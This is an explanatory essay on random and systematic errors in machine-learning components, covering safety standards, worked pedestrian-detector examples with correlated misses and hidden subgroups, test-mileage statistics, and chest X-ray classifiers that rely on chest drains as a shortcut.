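# Random and Systematic Errors in Machine-Learning Components, and Why High Accuracy Does Not Rule Out Functional Insufficiencies

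## Random errors, systematic errors and functional insufficiencies

A machine-learning component of a system gets its behaviour from example data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include software that looks for pedestrians in a car's camera images and software that reads X-rays. Engineers sort the mistakes such components make into two kinds. A random error varies between repetitions of the same situation, and a probability distribution can describe it. A systematic error recurs whenever a particular condition holds, because it has a fixed cause, such as a wrong assumption or missing data.

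Developers usually summarise a component by its aggregate accuracy, the share of correct outputs over a whole test set or period of operation. Accuracy counts random and systematic errors alike, so a detector that occasionally misses people at random can have the same score as one that misses everyone in a wheelchair. The second detector has a functional insufficiency, the safety engineer's term for a shortcoming in the specification or performance of a function that can lead to hazardous behaviour even though nothing has broken.

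### Error in measurements and in learned models

The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from measurement and is older than machine learning. Suppose a kitchen scale has not been reset to zero and reads 30 grams too heavy, which is a systematic error. Its readings also scatter randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 grams. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 10/√n grams, so after 100 readings the scatter is down to 1 gram, but the average is still 30 grams too heavy. Repeating the measurement reveals the scatter because the readings differ, but they all share the 30-gram error, so finding it requires putting a known weight on the scale. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, railway and car companies, adds that most measurements have both kinds of error and that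 separating them can be difficult or costly.

Statisticians apply the same split to learned models. Let f(x) be the true value for an input x, say the distance to a pedestrian in a camera image, and let y be a measurement of that distance, equal to f(x) plus noise that averages to zero. A random draw of training data yields a model with prediction h(x); a different draw would have yielded a different prediction. Write m(x) for the average prediction over all the training sets that might have come up. The gap between measurement and prediction is then a sum of three gaps:

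y − h(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − h(x)]

Square both sides and average over the noise and over the training sets. The products of different brackets average to zero, because the noise and the deviation of h(x) from its own mean each average to zero and neither depends on the other. What remains is

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Here the noise term is the average of [y − f(x)]². The bias is m(x) − f(x), the error of the average answer. The variance is the average squared distance of h(x) from m(x).

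In a numerical example, the pedestrian stands 20 metres away and the reference instrument reads 19 or 21 metres with equal probability, which gives a noise term of 1. Two training methods each produce five models, one from each of five training sets. For simplicity, these five sets stand for all possible training sets.

| | Five estimates (metres) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
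|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 | 24 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Method B | 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 19 |

Both methods score 19. Averaging the five models of method B gives exactly 20 metres and reduces the expected squared error to 1, which is only the instrument's noise. Averaging the five models of method A gives 24 metres and an expected squared error of 17. The score alone does not show that averaging removes most of method B's error but little of method A's. The sum is exact for squared error. There is no equally clean version for outputs that are simply right or wrong, though people use the words bias and variance there too. For a language model, one can estimate a similar split by asking the same question many times.

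Delseny and colleagues also describe three sources of error in a learned model. Approximation error is the distance from the true function to the nearest function that the chosen type of model can represent, and more data does not reduce it. Estimation error arises because the model learns from only a sample of the possible inputs. Optimisation error arises when the training procedure stops short of the best solution for that sample. Roughly, approximation error shows up as bias, while much of the estimation and optimisation error changes between training sets or runs and so adds to the variance.

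### Random and systematic failures in the safety standards

Safety standards also classify equipment failures as random or systematic. IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reduces it to two principles: a life cycle of engineering practices for finding and removing design errors, and a probabilistic analysis of how failures affect safety. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles.

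*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) quotes the IEC 61508 definitions. A random failure is one "occurring at a random time" through degradation, such as the ageing of a part. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors can remove it. ISO 26262 defines systematic failures in almost the same words, and its definition of random hardware failures requires them to follow a probability distribution. An engineer can therefore give a relay a failure rate and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

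Conventional software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is present from the time it is written, and it causes the same failure whenever the inputs and internal state are the same. Copying the program onto a second computer copies the mistake too. Engineers who work to these standards therefore classify software failures as systematic, and they rely on strict development processes rather than the failure rates that hardware engineers calculate.

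Aviation does much the same. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a failure condition of "minor" severity is allowed a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour, and that engineers pass such targets down to hardware items but not to software. Instead, they assign software a development assurance level, which requires a more rigorous development process when a failure could have more severe effects.

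### Are machine-learning errors random or systematic?

Petersen and colleagues infer from IEC 61508 that all faults in a trained network are systematic, because the network is software and software fails only systematically. They caution that the standard does not explicitly address machine learning. Their examples, a biased dataset and a fragile model, fit the inference because both result from an imperfect design process, much as a bug does. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) likewise describes the insufficiencies of deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, as "systematic and latent weaknesses" that become apparent only on particular data.

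*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) acknowledges that machine learning has faults of its own, in the layout of the network, the learning algorithm or the training set. It argues that these faults can only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, and that ordinary software also fails mostly by giving an incorrect output for some input. On this argument, the analysis of failures needs no change, although the tools for finding faults do.

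Delseny and colleagues disagree. They argue that all machine-learning modelling is stochastic by nature, and so subject to random error, and that it also inherits both random and systematic measurement errors from its training data. They cite the terms "bias" and "variance" as evidence that the field already recognises both kinds of error. They conclude that software standards that consider only systematic errors, including ISO 26262, do not in their present form apply to machine-learned software, and that a component's specification should state an acceptable error rate, as it would for a piece of hardware. *VEDLIoT* (2022), a paper on deep learning in connected devices, also rejects the assumption that software has only systematic faults, because of the "probabilistic nature of deep learning".

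The argument from variance does not show that a deployed model's errors are random. Variance describes how predictions would differ if someone drew new training data and trained again. Delseny and colleagues restrict their white paper to models whose training ends before the system enters service, so nobody trains them again. If a company ships the method B model that answers 26 metres, its customers get an error of 6 metres every time that image comes up. Chance affected the model during development, but the resulting error is fixed in the product. *VEDLIoT* gives the supporting reason that nobody can guarantee a network's performance because its behaviour depends on its data. This shows only that engineers are uncertain about the network, and they can be just as uncertain about a systematic error such as a bug that nobody has found yet.

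Calling every error systematic also has a weakness. A pedestrian detection can vanish in one video frame and return in the next, although the car and the pedestrian have hardly moved. Knowing that identical pixels would produce the same result again is little help to the designer of the braking logic, because the exact same image will never recur. Much of the disagreement goes away once each side states whether it means repeating the exact input or repeating a similar situation.

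| What someone repeats | What changes between repetitions | How the errors behave |
|---|---|---|
| The same image, pixel for pixel | Nothing | The network is always right or always wrong |
| The same scene, photographed again | Sensor noise | Errors scatter if the image lies close to the boundary between two answers; otherwise they recur |
| The same question to a model that samples its output | The random draw of the output | An answer can be right once and wrong the next time |
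| The training run | Random seed, sometimes the training data | Each run gives a different network, whose own errors then stay fixed |
| The draw of a road scene | The scene | Errors turn up at some rate, although the result for each exact input is fixed |

Petersen and colleagues report that changing the random seed, initial settings or implementation can lead to widely differing models, which supports the row on training runs.

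Pai works out the mathematics for identical images and for drawn scenes. A network that has stopped learning is a fixed function f, so an identical input always gets the same response, correct or incorrect. If inputs x occur in operation with probability Pr(x), one can still define

probability of failure = Σ Pr(x) · 1(x)

where 1(x) equals 1 for every input that f gets wrong and 0 for the rest, and the sum runs over all inputs. All the chance in this formula lies in which inputs turn up. The resulting number belongs to a network and an environment together: a car that moves from a motorway to a street outside a school acquires a new failure probability with the same network on board. Pai accordingly treats the probability as constant only for as long as the distribution of inputs is stable. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds that nobody can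 perfectly characterise that distribution for a system as complex as automated driving, so any failure rate is an approximation. A simple count of failures over test inputs also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which makes the choice of test inputs matter a great deal.

There is a further catch in treating fixed errors as if they were random, and Pai's own example brings it out. An aircraft braking system looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. A network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of them. The target is to fail in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the other images, then the probability of 7 or more misses is

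Σ C(12, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ for k = 7 to 12, or about 0.00005

which is well inside the target. But successive images of one sign resemble each other, and Pai acknowledges that the assumption of independence does not hold for them. Imagine the opposite extreme, in which all the misses fall on one sign in ten, a badly faded one perhaps, and the network misses that sign in all 12 images. The miss rate per image is still 0.1. The probability of failing to confirm a sign is now also 0.1, which is 500 times the target and about 2,000 times the figure for independent misses. Pai uses the independent model only to set requirements, and wants engineers to verify the finished component on correlated images. That would expose the faded signs, provided the test contains enough of them.

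The remaining dispute is about practice. Pai enters the network's failure probability into a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failures of parts into the failure of a system, and concedes that the recommended practice in aviation reserves such entries for hardware. This seems defensible as a way of budgeting risk. However, engineers cannot determine from a failure rate which signs to add to the training data. To do that, they have to treat the errors as systematic and look for the condition that makes them recur.

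### From insufficiency to hazardous behaviour

ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. According to Delseny and colleagues, engineers realized during the standard's revision between 2016 and 2018 that a vehicle could violate a safety goal even when none of its systems had failed. For example, bug-free software can fail to detect a pedestrian even when the camera feeding it works perfectly. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", and names machine learning among the technologies to which it particularly applies. ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but holds that they need their own measures to complement those in ISO 26262.

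ISO 21448 defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. It has an effect only when a triggering condition, some circumstance in operation, activates it. The affected element, for instance the perception software, then gives a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if the situation also exposes somebody to the hazard and nobody brings it under control in time.

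*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a road sign to illustrate how a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. Developers train a network on traffic-sign data that contain nothing like one particular sign ordering drivers to stop. The resulting insufficiency is a failure to generalise to that sign, and the car may drive for months without any consequence. Then the sign appears at a junction (the triggering condition). The network does not recognise it (the wrong output), and the car does not stop (the hazardous behaviour). Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the crossing traffic and on whether a driver brakes.

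The chain can break at several points. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, the classification is wrong, but the car stops and there is no hazardous behaviour. Burton puts a post-processing step between the model and the vehicle's action, with plausibility checks, redundant calculations or the suppression of outputs for unfamiliar inputs. He counts a safety-related failure only where this step does not compensate for the error. Sometimes harm requires two insufficiencies. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant that the driver must supervise, with a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and a different one keeps the camera from detecting inattention. Harm occurs only if both coincide with an inattentive driver.

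The same wrong output can also result from quite different causal chains. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that misses an ordinary stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead it. The problem in that case is that the network is brittle, and the remedies they list include training on such patterns and combining several sensors. More pictures of unusual signs would help with the unfamiliar sign but would probably do little against the patch. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that engineers should begin with the sources of an insufficiency, because they cannot choose the repair from a list of wrong outputs alone.

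### Where functional insufficiencies come from

A specification can be wrong before anyone has collected any data. Delseny and colleagues quote a dictionary definition of "pedestrian" as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. A team that labels its images by this definition will train a network to ignore wheelchair users. The test labels follow the same definition, so the team will count this behaviour as correct, and the accuracy figure won't reveal the problem. Writing "person" instead comes closer to the intention, but they admit that it is very ambiguous. Burton points out that a requirement like "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify at what distance, how far hidden behind other objects, or how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

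Wrong modelling assumptions come from how the network is designed and trained. Training minimises a loss function, which measures how bad the errors on the training examples are. Abrecht and colleagues observe that standard loss functions weight every example equally. But Delseny and colleagues note that a missed pedestrian may be catastrophic, while a false detection leads to needless hard braking. The choice of network type also introduces an assumption. Sämann and colleagues remark that the convolutional networks most developers use for images do not exploit the continuity between video frames. A network that handles each frame separately retains no information about a pedestrian who has just stepped behind a van. Collecting more images of the same kind does not correct either assumption.

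A component's design may be sound but its data incomplete. Abrecht and colleagues write that some object types are so rare on the road that a detector may never become as accurate on them as on common ones, and a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent mild one. The reason the examples are missing matters. If a type of sign is absent from the data by bad luck, a larger collection made in the same way will probably include it. If the cars that recorded the data never drove in the region that uses the sign, the gap will remain however much they record, just as the kitchen scale stays 30 grams out after any number of readings.

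Finally, a network that was adequate at release can become inadequate as its sensors age and its environment changes. Sämann and colleagues list new car models, different clothing, another camera lens and a shifted mounting angle as changes that can lower accuracy, and they expect a network trained on European-looking cities to do worse in Asia. A move to another continent may take the car outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and the manufacturer can rule out such a move. New clothes and car models, however, appear inside the domain, and tests run before they appeared cannot include them. ISO 21448 therefore covers monitoring on the road as well as the evidence that a manufacturer needs before release.

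## A pedestrian detector with 99% accuracy: a worked example

The following example is fictional, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Two pedestrian detectors each process ten camera frames a second, and each misses the pedestrian in 1% of the frames that contain one. Both therefore have an accuracy of 99% on those frames. (Engineers call this figure recall. It ignores false alarms, in which a detector reports a pedestrian who is not there.)

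Detector A makes random errors. In each frame, it has a 1% chance of missing a pedestrian, regardless of what happened in the previous frame. Detector B makes systematic errors. It finds 99% of pedestrians in every frame and never finds the other 1%, perhaps because its training data included nobody like them.

### Runs of consecutive misses

One missed frame lasts a tenth of a second and seldom matters. Ten in a row last a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. For detector A, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. For detector B it is 0.01, because if it misses a pedestrian in one frame, it misses that pedestrian in every frame.

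Suppose a test shows each detector 10,000 pedestrians for ten frames each. Both detectors miss the pedestrian in about 1,000 of the 100,000 frames. Detector A misses about 956 different people at least once, but only about 43 of them in more than one frame. Detector B misses only 100 people, but it misses them in all ten frames.

The scoring rules can reveal or hide this difference. According to *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), a test may ignore a single missed frame in the middle of an otherwise complete track if that frame is irrelevant to the driving task. About 98% of detector A's misses have no other miss next to them, so this rule would raise its score to roughly 99.98%, while detector B's score would stay at 99%.

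Real detectors lie between these extremes. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that misses persist because they depend mainly on the object and its surroundings, which change little from one frame to the next. In their example, from a set of recorded drives called KITTI, a detector using lidar (laser ranging) loses a car for three frames and then finds it again. The car was far away, and its black surface probably absorbed the laser light. A tracker, the software that links detections over time, has to judge whether the car is still there. It begins 99.9% sure. If it assumes that misses are independent and have a probability of 5%, Bayes' rule gives

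0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11

and the tracker almost gives up on a real car. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, the probability stays at 0.875.

Motro and Ghosh model persistence with a Markov chain, in which each state's probability depends only on the previous state. A simple version for the fictional detectors needs one number, q, the probability that another miss follows a miss. The probability of missing ten given consecutive frames is 0.01 × q⁹.

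| Probability q that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (detector A) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 51,000 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 260 |
| 1 (detector B) | 1 in 100 |

The miss rate per frame is 1% in every row, since a detector whose misses last longer also begins missing less often.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, did a similar calculation for a real lidar detector in a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. They found from physics and simulation that another half second without braking, or five more frames, could then make a crash unavoidable. To be cautious, they counted any 14 misses among the 55 frames of the longest approach as hazardous, even if the misses were not consecutive. The detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of KITTI frames.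 Assuming independent misses and adding a margin for sampling error, they calculated that the probability of a hazardous number of misses was at most 1 in 10,000 per approach.

They concede that assuming independence suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector will probably keep missing in all later frames once it has missed them in one. If the detector never recognises one stopped car in 1,000, the miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the probability of 14 misses rises to at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their bound. Whether errors are independent also depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues would treat position errors due to rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not those due to the reflective paint of an oncoming car.

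Very long runs of misses do occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) shows a recorded drive in which none of a detector's outputs matched a real vehicle almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames at ten frames a second. Even if the detector missed half of all frames independently, the probability of 160 misses in a row would be below 10⁻⁴⁸. The detector may have reported something nearby that was too badly placed to count as a match, but that would also be a persistent error.

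### A small group inside the average

Averages over people can conceal as much as averages over frames. Engineers call a subset of inputs that share a property a slice. Suppose wheelchair users are 0.5% of pedestrians, and a detector C misses 40% of them but only 0.8% of everyone else. Its total miss rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each slice:

0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.008 = 0.00200 + 0.00796 ≈ 0.01

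A test with one image each of 10,000 pedestrians will include about 50 wheelchair users. Detector C misses about 20 of them and about 80 of the other 9,950 people, so its accuracy is again 99%.

The developers could raise the accuracy to 99.2% by cutting the miss rate for wheelchair users to 0.8%. They could also reach 99.2% by cutting the miss rate for everyone else from 0.8% to 0.6% and leaving the rate for wheelchair users unchanged. Someone who sees only the accuracy figure cannot tell which change they made.

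A slice that makes up a share w of the test set and has miss rate m adds w × m to the total miss rate, so m can be at most the total miss rate divided by w. If the total is 1%, a slice that makes up a tenth of the test set can have a miss rate of at most 10%. If a slice makes up 1% of the test set or less, the detector could miss every pedestrian in it and still score 99%.

Counting the slice separately solves this problem but leaves few cases. With 20 misses among 50 wheelchair users, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 28% to 54%. That is imprecise but enough to show that something is wrong. A good result from so few people is harder to interpret.

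### How much a test without failures proves

Imagine that a different detector finds all 50 wheelchair users. If its true miss rate for them is p, and the 50 cases are independent, the probability of a perfect result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. For n cases it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

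For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 wheelchair users, it gives 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). A perfect score on these 50 is therefore compatible with a miss rate about seven times the 0.8% for other pedestrians. The vehicle's acceptance criteria determine whether that rate is tolerable.

To lower the bound to 0.8%, the detector would have to find 375 wheelchair users without a miss. A test set that samples pedestrians without selecting for wheelchair users would need about 75,000 people to include that many, so looking for wheelchair users deliberately takes far less effort. They also have to be different people in different places, because fifty frames of one wheelchair user are closer to one trial than to fifty, as detector B shows.

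Salay and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with crowded scenes. Their detector missed slightly fewer cars in these scenes than in others (4.5% against 5.2%), although they had expected crowded scenes to be harder. But they had only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 others, so adding a margin for sampling error raised the 4.5% miss rate to 11%. Under their independence assumption, the bound on the probability of 14 misses was then about 180 times higher for crowded scenes than for the rest. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but account for almost nine-tenths of the final risk bound. Most of this apparent risk comes from a shortage of data, and collecting more crowded frames could remove it.

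The rule of three also applies to miles on the road. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, examines how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, which a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

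That is the best case, because it assumes that no deaths occur. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would occur. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence. The failure-free distance is much shorter for less serious events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

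Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but that would already put a large number of cars on public roads. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, is more optimistic, estimating that validating a fleet typically takes only millions of miles in the United States or China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden. Young uses a different criterion, based on the "Vision Zero" goal for fatal crashes, so the totals are not directly comparable, but both analyses imply that more miles are necessary where human drivers are already safer.

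Mileage totals can also be divided into slices. If 0.5% of the 275 million miles were in snow, the fleet would have driven about 1.4 million miles in snow. If no deaths occurred in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate in snow would be about 218 per 100 million miles, 200 times the bound for all miles together.

### Why more test data may not help

More data reduce sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it comes from. With a hundred times as many cases, this error shrinks to a tenth, like the scatter of the kitchen scale. But a confidence interval is valid only for the population the test set comes from.

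Suppose detector C's developers recorded all their images on routes that wheelchair users avoid because of high kerbs, then divided the images at random into training and test sets. Neither set contains a wheelchair user, so the tests measure the 0.8% miss rate for everyone else, while the true rate on the road is close to 1%. With 1,000 test pedestrians, the 95% interval is roughly 0.25% to 1.35%, which includes the true rate. With 100,000, the interval narrows to about 0.75% to 0.85% and excludes the true rate, so the extra data make the developers more confident in a wrong estimate.

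The usual way of testing makes this problem likely. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers measure the best-known image-recognition scores on test data that they assume to come from the same distribution as the training data. The survey describes a pedestrian detector that was trained on summer images and then had to detect people in winter clothes. More summer images would not have revealed the problem. Salay and colleagues describe the conditions in KITTI as clear summer days in a small city, so a miss rate measured on KITTI does not indicate the miss rate in snow or darkness, however many frames it is based on.

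To find a shared gap, engineers need information from outside the data. They could compare the dataset with travel surveys, record in new places or ask wheelchair users where they go. They also have to check that the labels count wheelchair users as pedestrians.

### Telling random errors from systematic ones

Diagnosis starts with a list of known errors, which can contain too many false alarms and too few missed objects. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that test drivers easily spot false alarms, because the car often brakes or swerves for nothing. Missed objects are harder to notice, particularly if they were never in the car's path. Drivers' reports are therefore a poor sample of the detector's errors, and engineers also need labelled recordings.

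Engineers can run the detector again on each missed frame. If the output changes, something in the software or hardware varies between runs. The output usually stays the same, but this reveals little, because even a miss caused by random sensor noise repeats when the noise is part of the stored image.

Engineers can learn more by changing the frame slightly, such as by adding a little noise, altering the brightness or shifting the picture by a few pixels. Better still, they can use neighbouring frames or photograph the scene again. If the detector finds the pedestrian in about half the versions, the original was close to the boundary between detection and a miss, and the result was due to chance. If it misses the pedestrian in nearly all of them, the cause is something the changes did not affect.

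Scatter can have a systematic cause, though. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of the predicted probability that a stop sign is present. On a rainy night, this confidence rose and then fell again. In heavy rain with the sign partly hidden, detection came late. Such weather makes the results unreliable every time, even though they may vary from frame to frame. Making small changes to the input also tests only the changes the engineer thinks of, and adjusting the brightness does not test whether the detector recognises a wheelchair user. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a steady, confident output does not prove that the detector is right.

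Next, engineers can retrain the detector on the same data with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the examples. If nine of ten retrained networks detect a pedestrian the original missed, the miss was probably bad luck in one training run. If all ten miss the same pedestrian, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data, the labels or the design. Retraining does not show which of these is responsible, and it cannot reveal failures on a group that is absent from the test images.

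Grouping the errors by condition exposes detector C's weakness. The engineers calculate separate miss rates by lighting, distance, clothing and wheelchair use, and find 20 misses among 50 people in one group and 80 among the other 9,950. This works only for conditions that someone has recorded. Salay and colleagues suggest listing the relevant conditions through a systematic hazard analysis of everything that can disturb computer vision, and software can search for further groups. A high miss rate in a group does not establish the cause. For example, wheelchair users are lower than most standing adults, so parked cars may hide them more often. A detector that misses partly hidden people would then miss more wheelchair users too.

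Finally, the engineers should check whether the errors cluster more than chance would explain. For errors over time, they can count how often one miss is followed by another. This happens 1% of the time for detector A and every time for detector B, provided the pedestrian is still in view. For groups of people, they can assume that everyone has the same 1% miss rate. Among 50 wheelchair users, they would expect 0.5 misses on average. The probability of 20 or more is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

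Smaller differences are harder to judge. A detector with no weak spots has a 1.4% chance of missing three or more people in a group of 50. Such a result looks significant if the engineers tested only one group, but if they tested 100 groups of this size, they should expect one or two such results by chance. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of groups, so a group would need at least five misses to count as significant. But a detector with a true miss rate of 6% for wheelchair users would reach five misses in only about 18% of such tests. The correction therefore reduces false alarms, but engineers who use it will overlook real weaknesses in small groups unless they collect more cases from the groups that look suspicious.

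### Errors of unequal severity

So far every miss has counted the same, which is how standard scores treat them. Kaul and colleagues object that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They propose rating a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. For an object that stands still in the car's path, the necessary deceleration is

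v² / [2 × (R − v × t)]

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time. At 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 50 metres away requires gentle braking of about 1.1 m/s². At 10 metres it requires 7.1 m/s², and at 8 metres 10 m/s², which they take as the limit for emergency braking.

They measure false alarms differently, by the total speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. One phantom object in their data lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h, although the braking in any single frame was moderate. Across two large driving datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend the measures for sorting errors and finding the important ones, but say that these cannot replace tests of the complete driving system.

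Two detectors that miss the same number of pedestrians can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose each misses 100 pedestrians, and a miss at close range counts as 100 times as harmful as a distant one. A detector with 5 close misses and 95 distant ones has a weighted harm of 595. A detector with 50 of each has a weighted harm of 5,050, more than eight times as much.

The direction of an error can matter as well as its size. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a controller that uses camera images to keep a pendulum upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the perception software reports 0.4, the controller still pushes it back towards the vertical. If the software reports 0, an error of the same size, the controller does nothing. Adding a penalty for risky errors to the loss function raised the average time before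 the pendulum failed from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500. In simulated aircraft encounters, the paper's approach reduced collision risk by up to 37%. A model can thus become safer without becoming more accurate overall, if its remaining errors are less dangerous.

The choice of weights is debatable, and a weighted score is still an average. If detector C misses wheelchair users at close range, a severity-weighted total can also hide this because there are few of them. Salay and colleagues partly avoid these problems by counting only misses that could contribute to a particular hazard, such as failing to detect the car directly ahead, and by calculating the rate separately for each hazard and condition. However, each rate then needs enough test cases of its own.

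## Chest X-ray classifiers and patient subgroups hidden in the average

The engineers in the previous example could count wheelchair users separately because they knew which pedestrians used wheelchairs. In medical images, a group with a high error rate often has no label, so nobody calculates that rate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hidden stratification" when a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. For instance, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a classifier could find most cancers while consistently missing a rare, aggressive kind.

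Their most serious example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many images labeled "pneumothorax" show patients whose doctors have already found and treated the condition.

### Treated and untreated collapsed lungs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. The classifier was a reproduction of a published one, and its AUC (area under the curve) for pneumothorax, 0.87, closely matched the published figure. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

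A radiologist then looked through the classifier's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a drain. To check this, Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, labelled the test images for drains and found one in about 80% of the pneumothorax images. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

To give a yes-or-no answer, a classifier needs a threshold score above which it reports the condition. With a threshold so low that half of the patients without a pneumothorax would get a false alarm, the classifier found 99% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 85% of those without. Out of 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 of them with drains, it would miss about 8 treated and 30 untreated ones. Untreated patients would make up a fifth of the cases but almost four-fifths of the misses. (These rates imply that the classifier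 finds 96% of all pneumothoraces, slightly more than the reported 94%, so the counts are approximate.)

Counting misses still understates the harm. Doctors already know about the pneumothorax in a patient with a drain, so a miss changes little. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider such patients to be at almost no risk from the pneumothorax, but an untreated one can be fatal. For software meant to alert doctors to cases they do not know about, the relevant AUC is 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry that a regulator could approve a model like this on its overall score, since the test images reflect the real mix of patients with pneumothorax.

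The error is systematic because it has a fixed cause and recurs among patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain. The classifier detects some of these patients, but its miss rate is higher for the group as a whole. More X-rays from the same hospitals would probably include about the same proportion of treated patients, so the drain would remain just as useful a clue.

### Shortcut or harder images?

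The classifier might also do worse on untreated patients (0.77 against 0.94) because their images are harder, and not only because it relies on the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists commonly miss them too.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared small pneumothoraces with and without a tube. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Half of the 4,758 chest X-rays in the test showed a pneumothorax. A tube was present in 74% of those images and 11% of the others. A rule that identified a pneumothorax only by the presence of a tube would be right for 81% of the images, but it would miss every pneumothorax in patients without a tube.

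Li and colleagues first left the models unchanged and trained only a simple final layer. The six models with medical training reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.96. Among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, 457 had a tube and 138 did not. Two of the models found about 96% of those with a tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing on those without. Further training of the whole network raised the share of tube-free cases found to 72% for one model and 59% for another.

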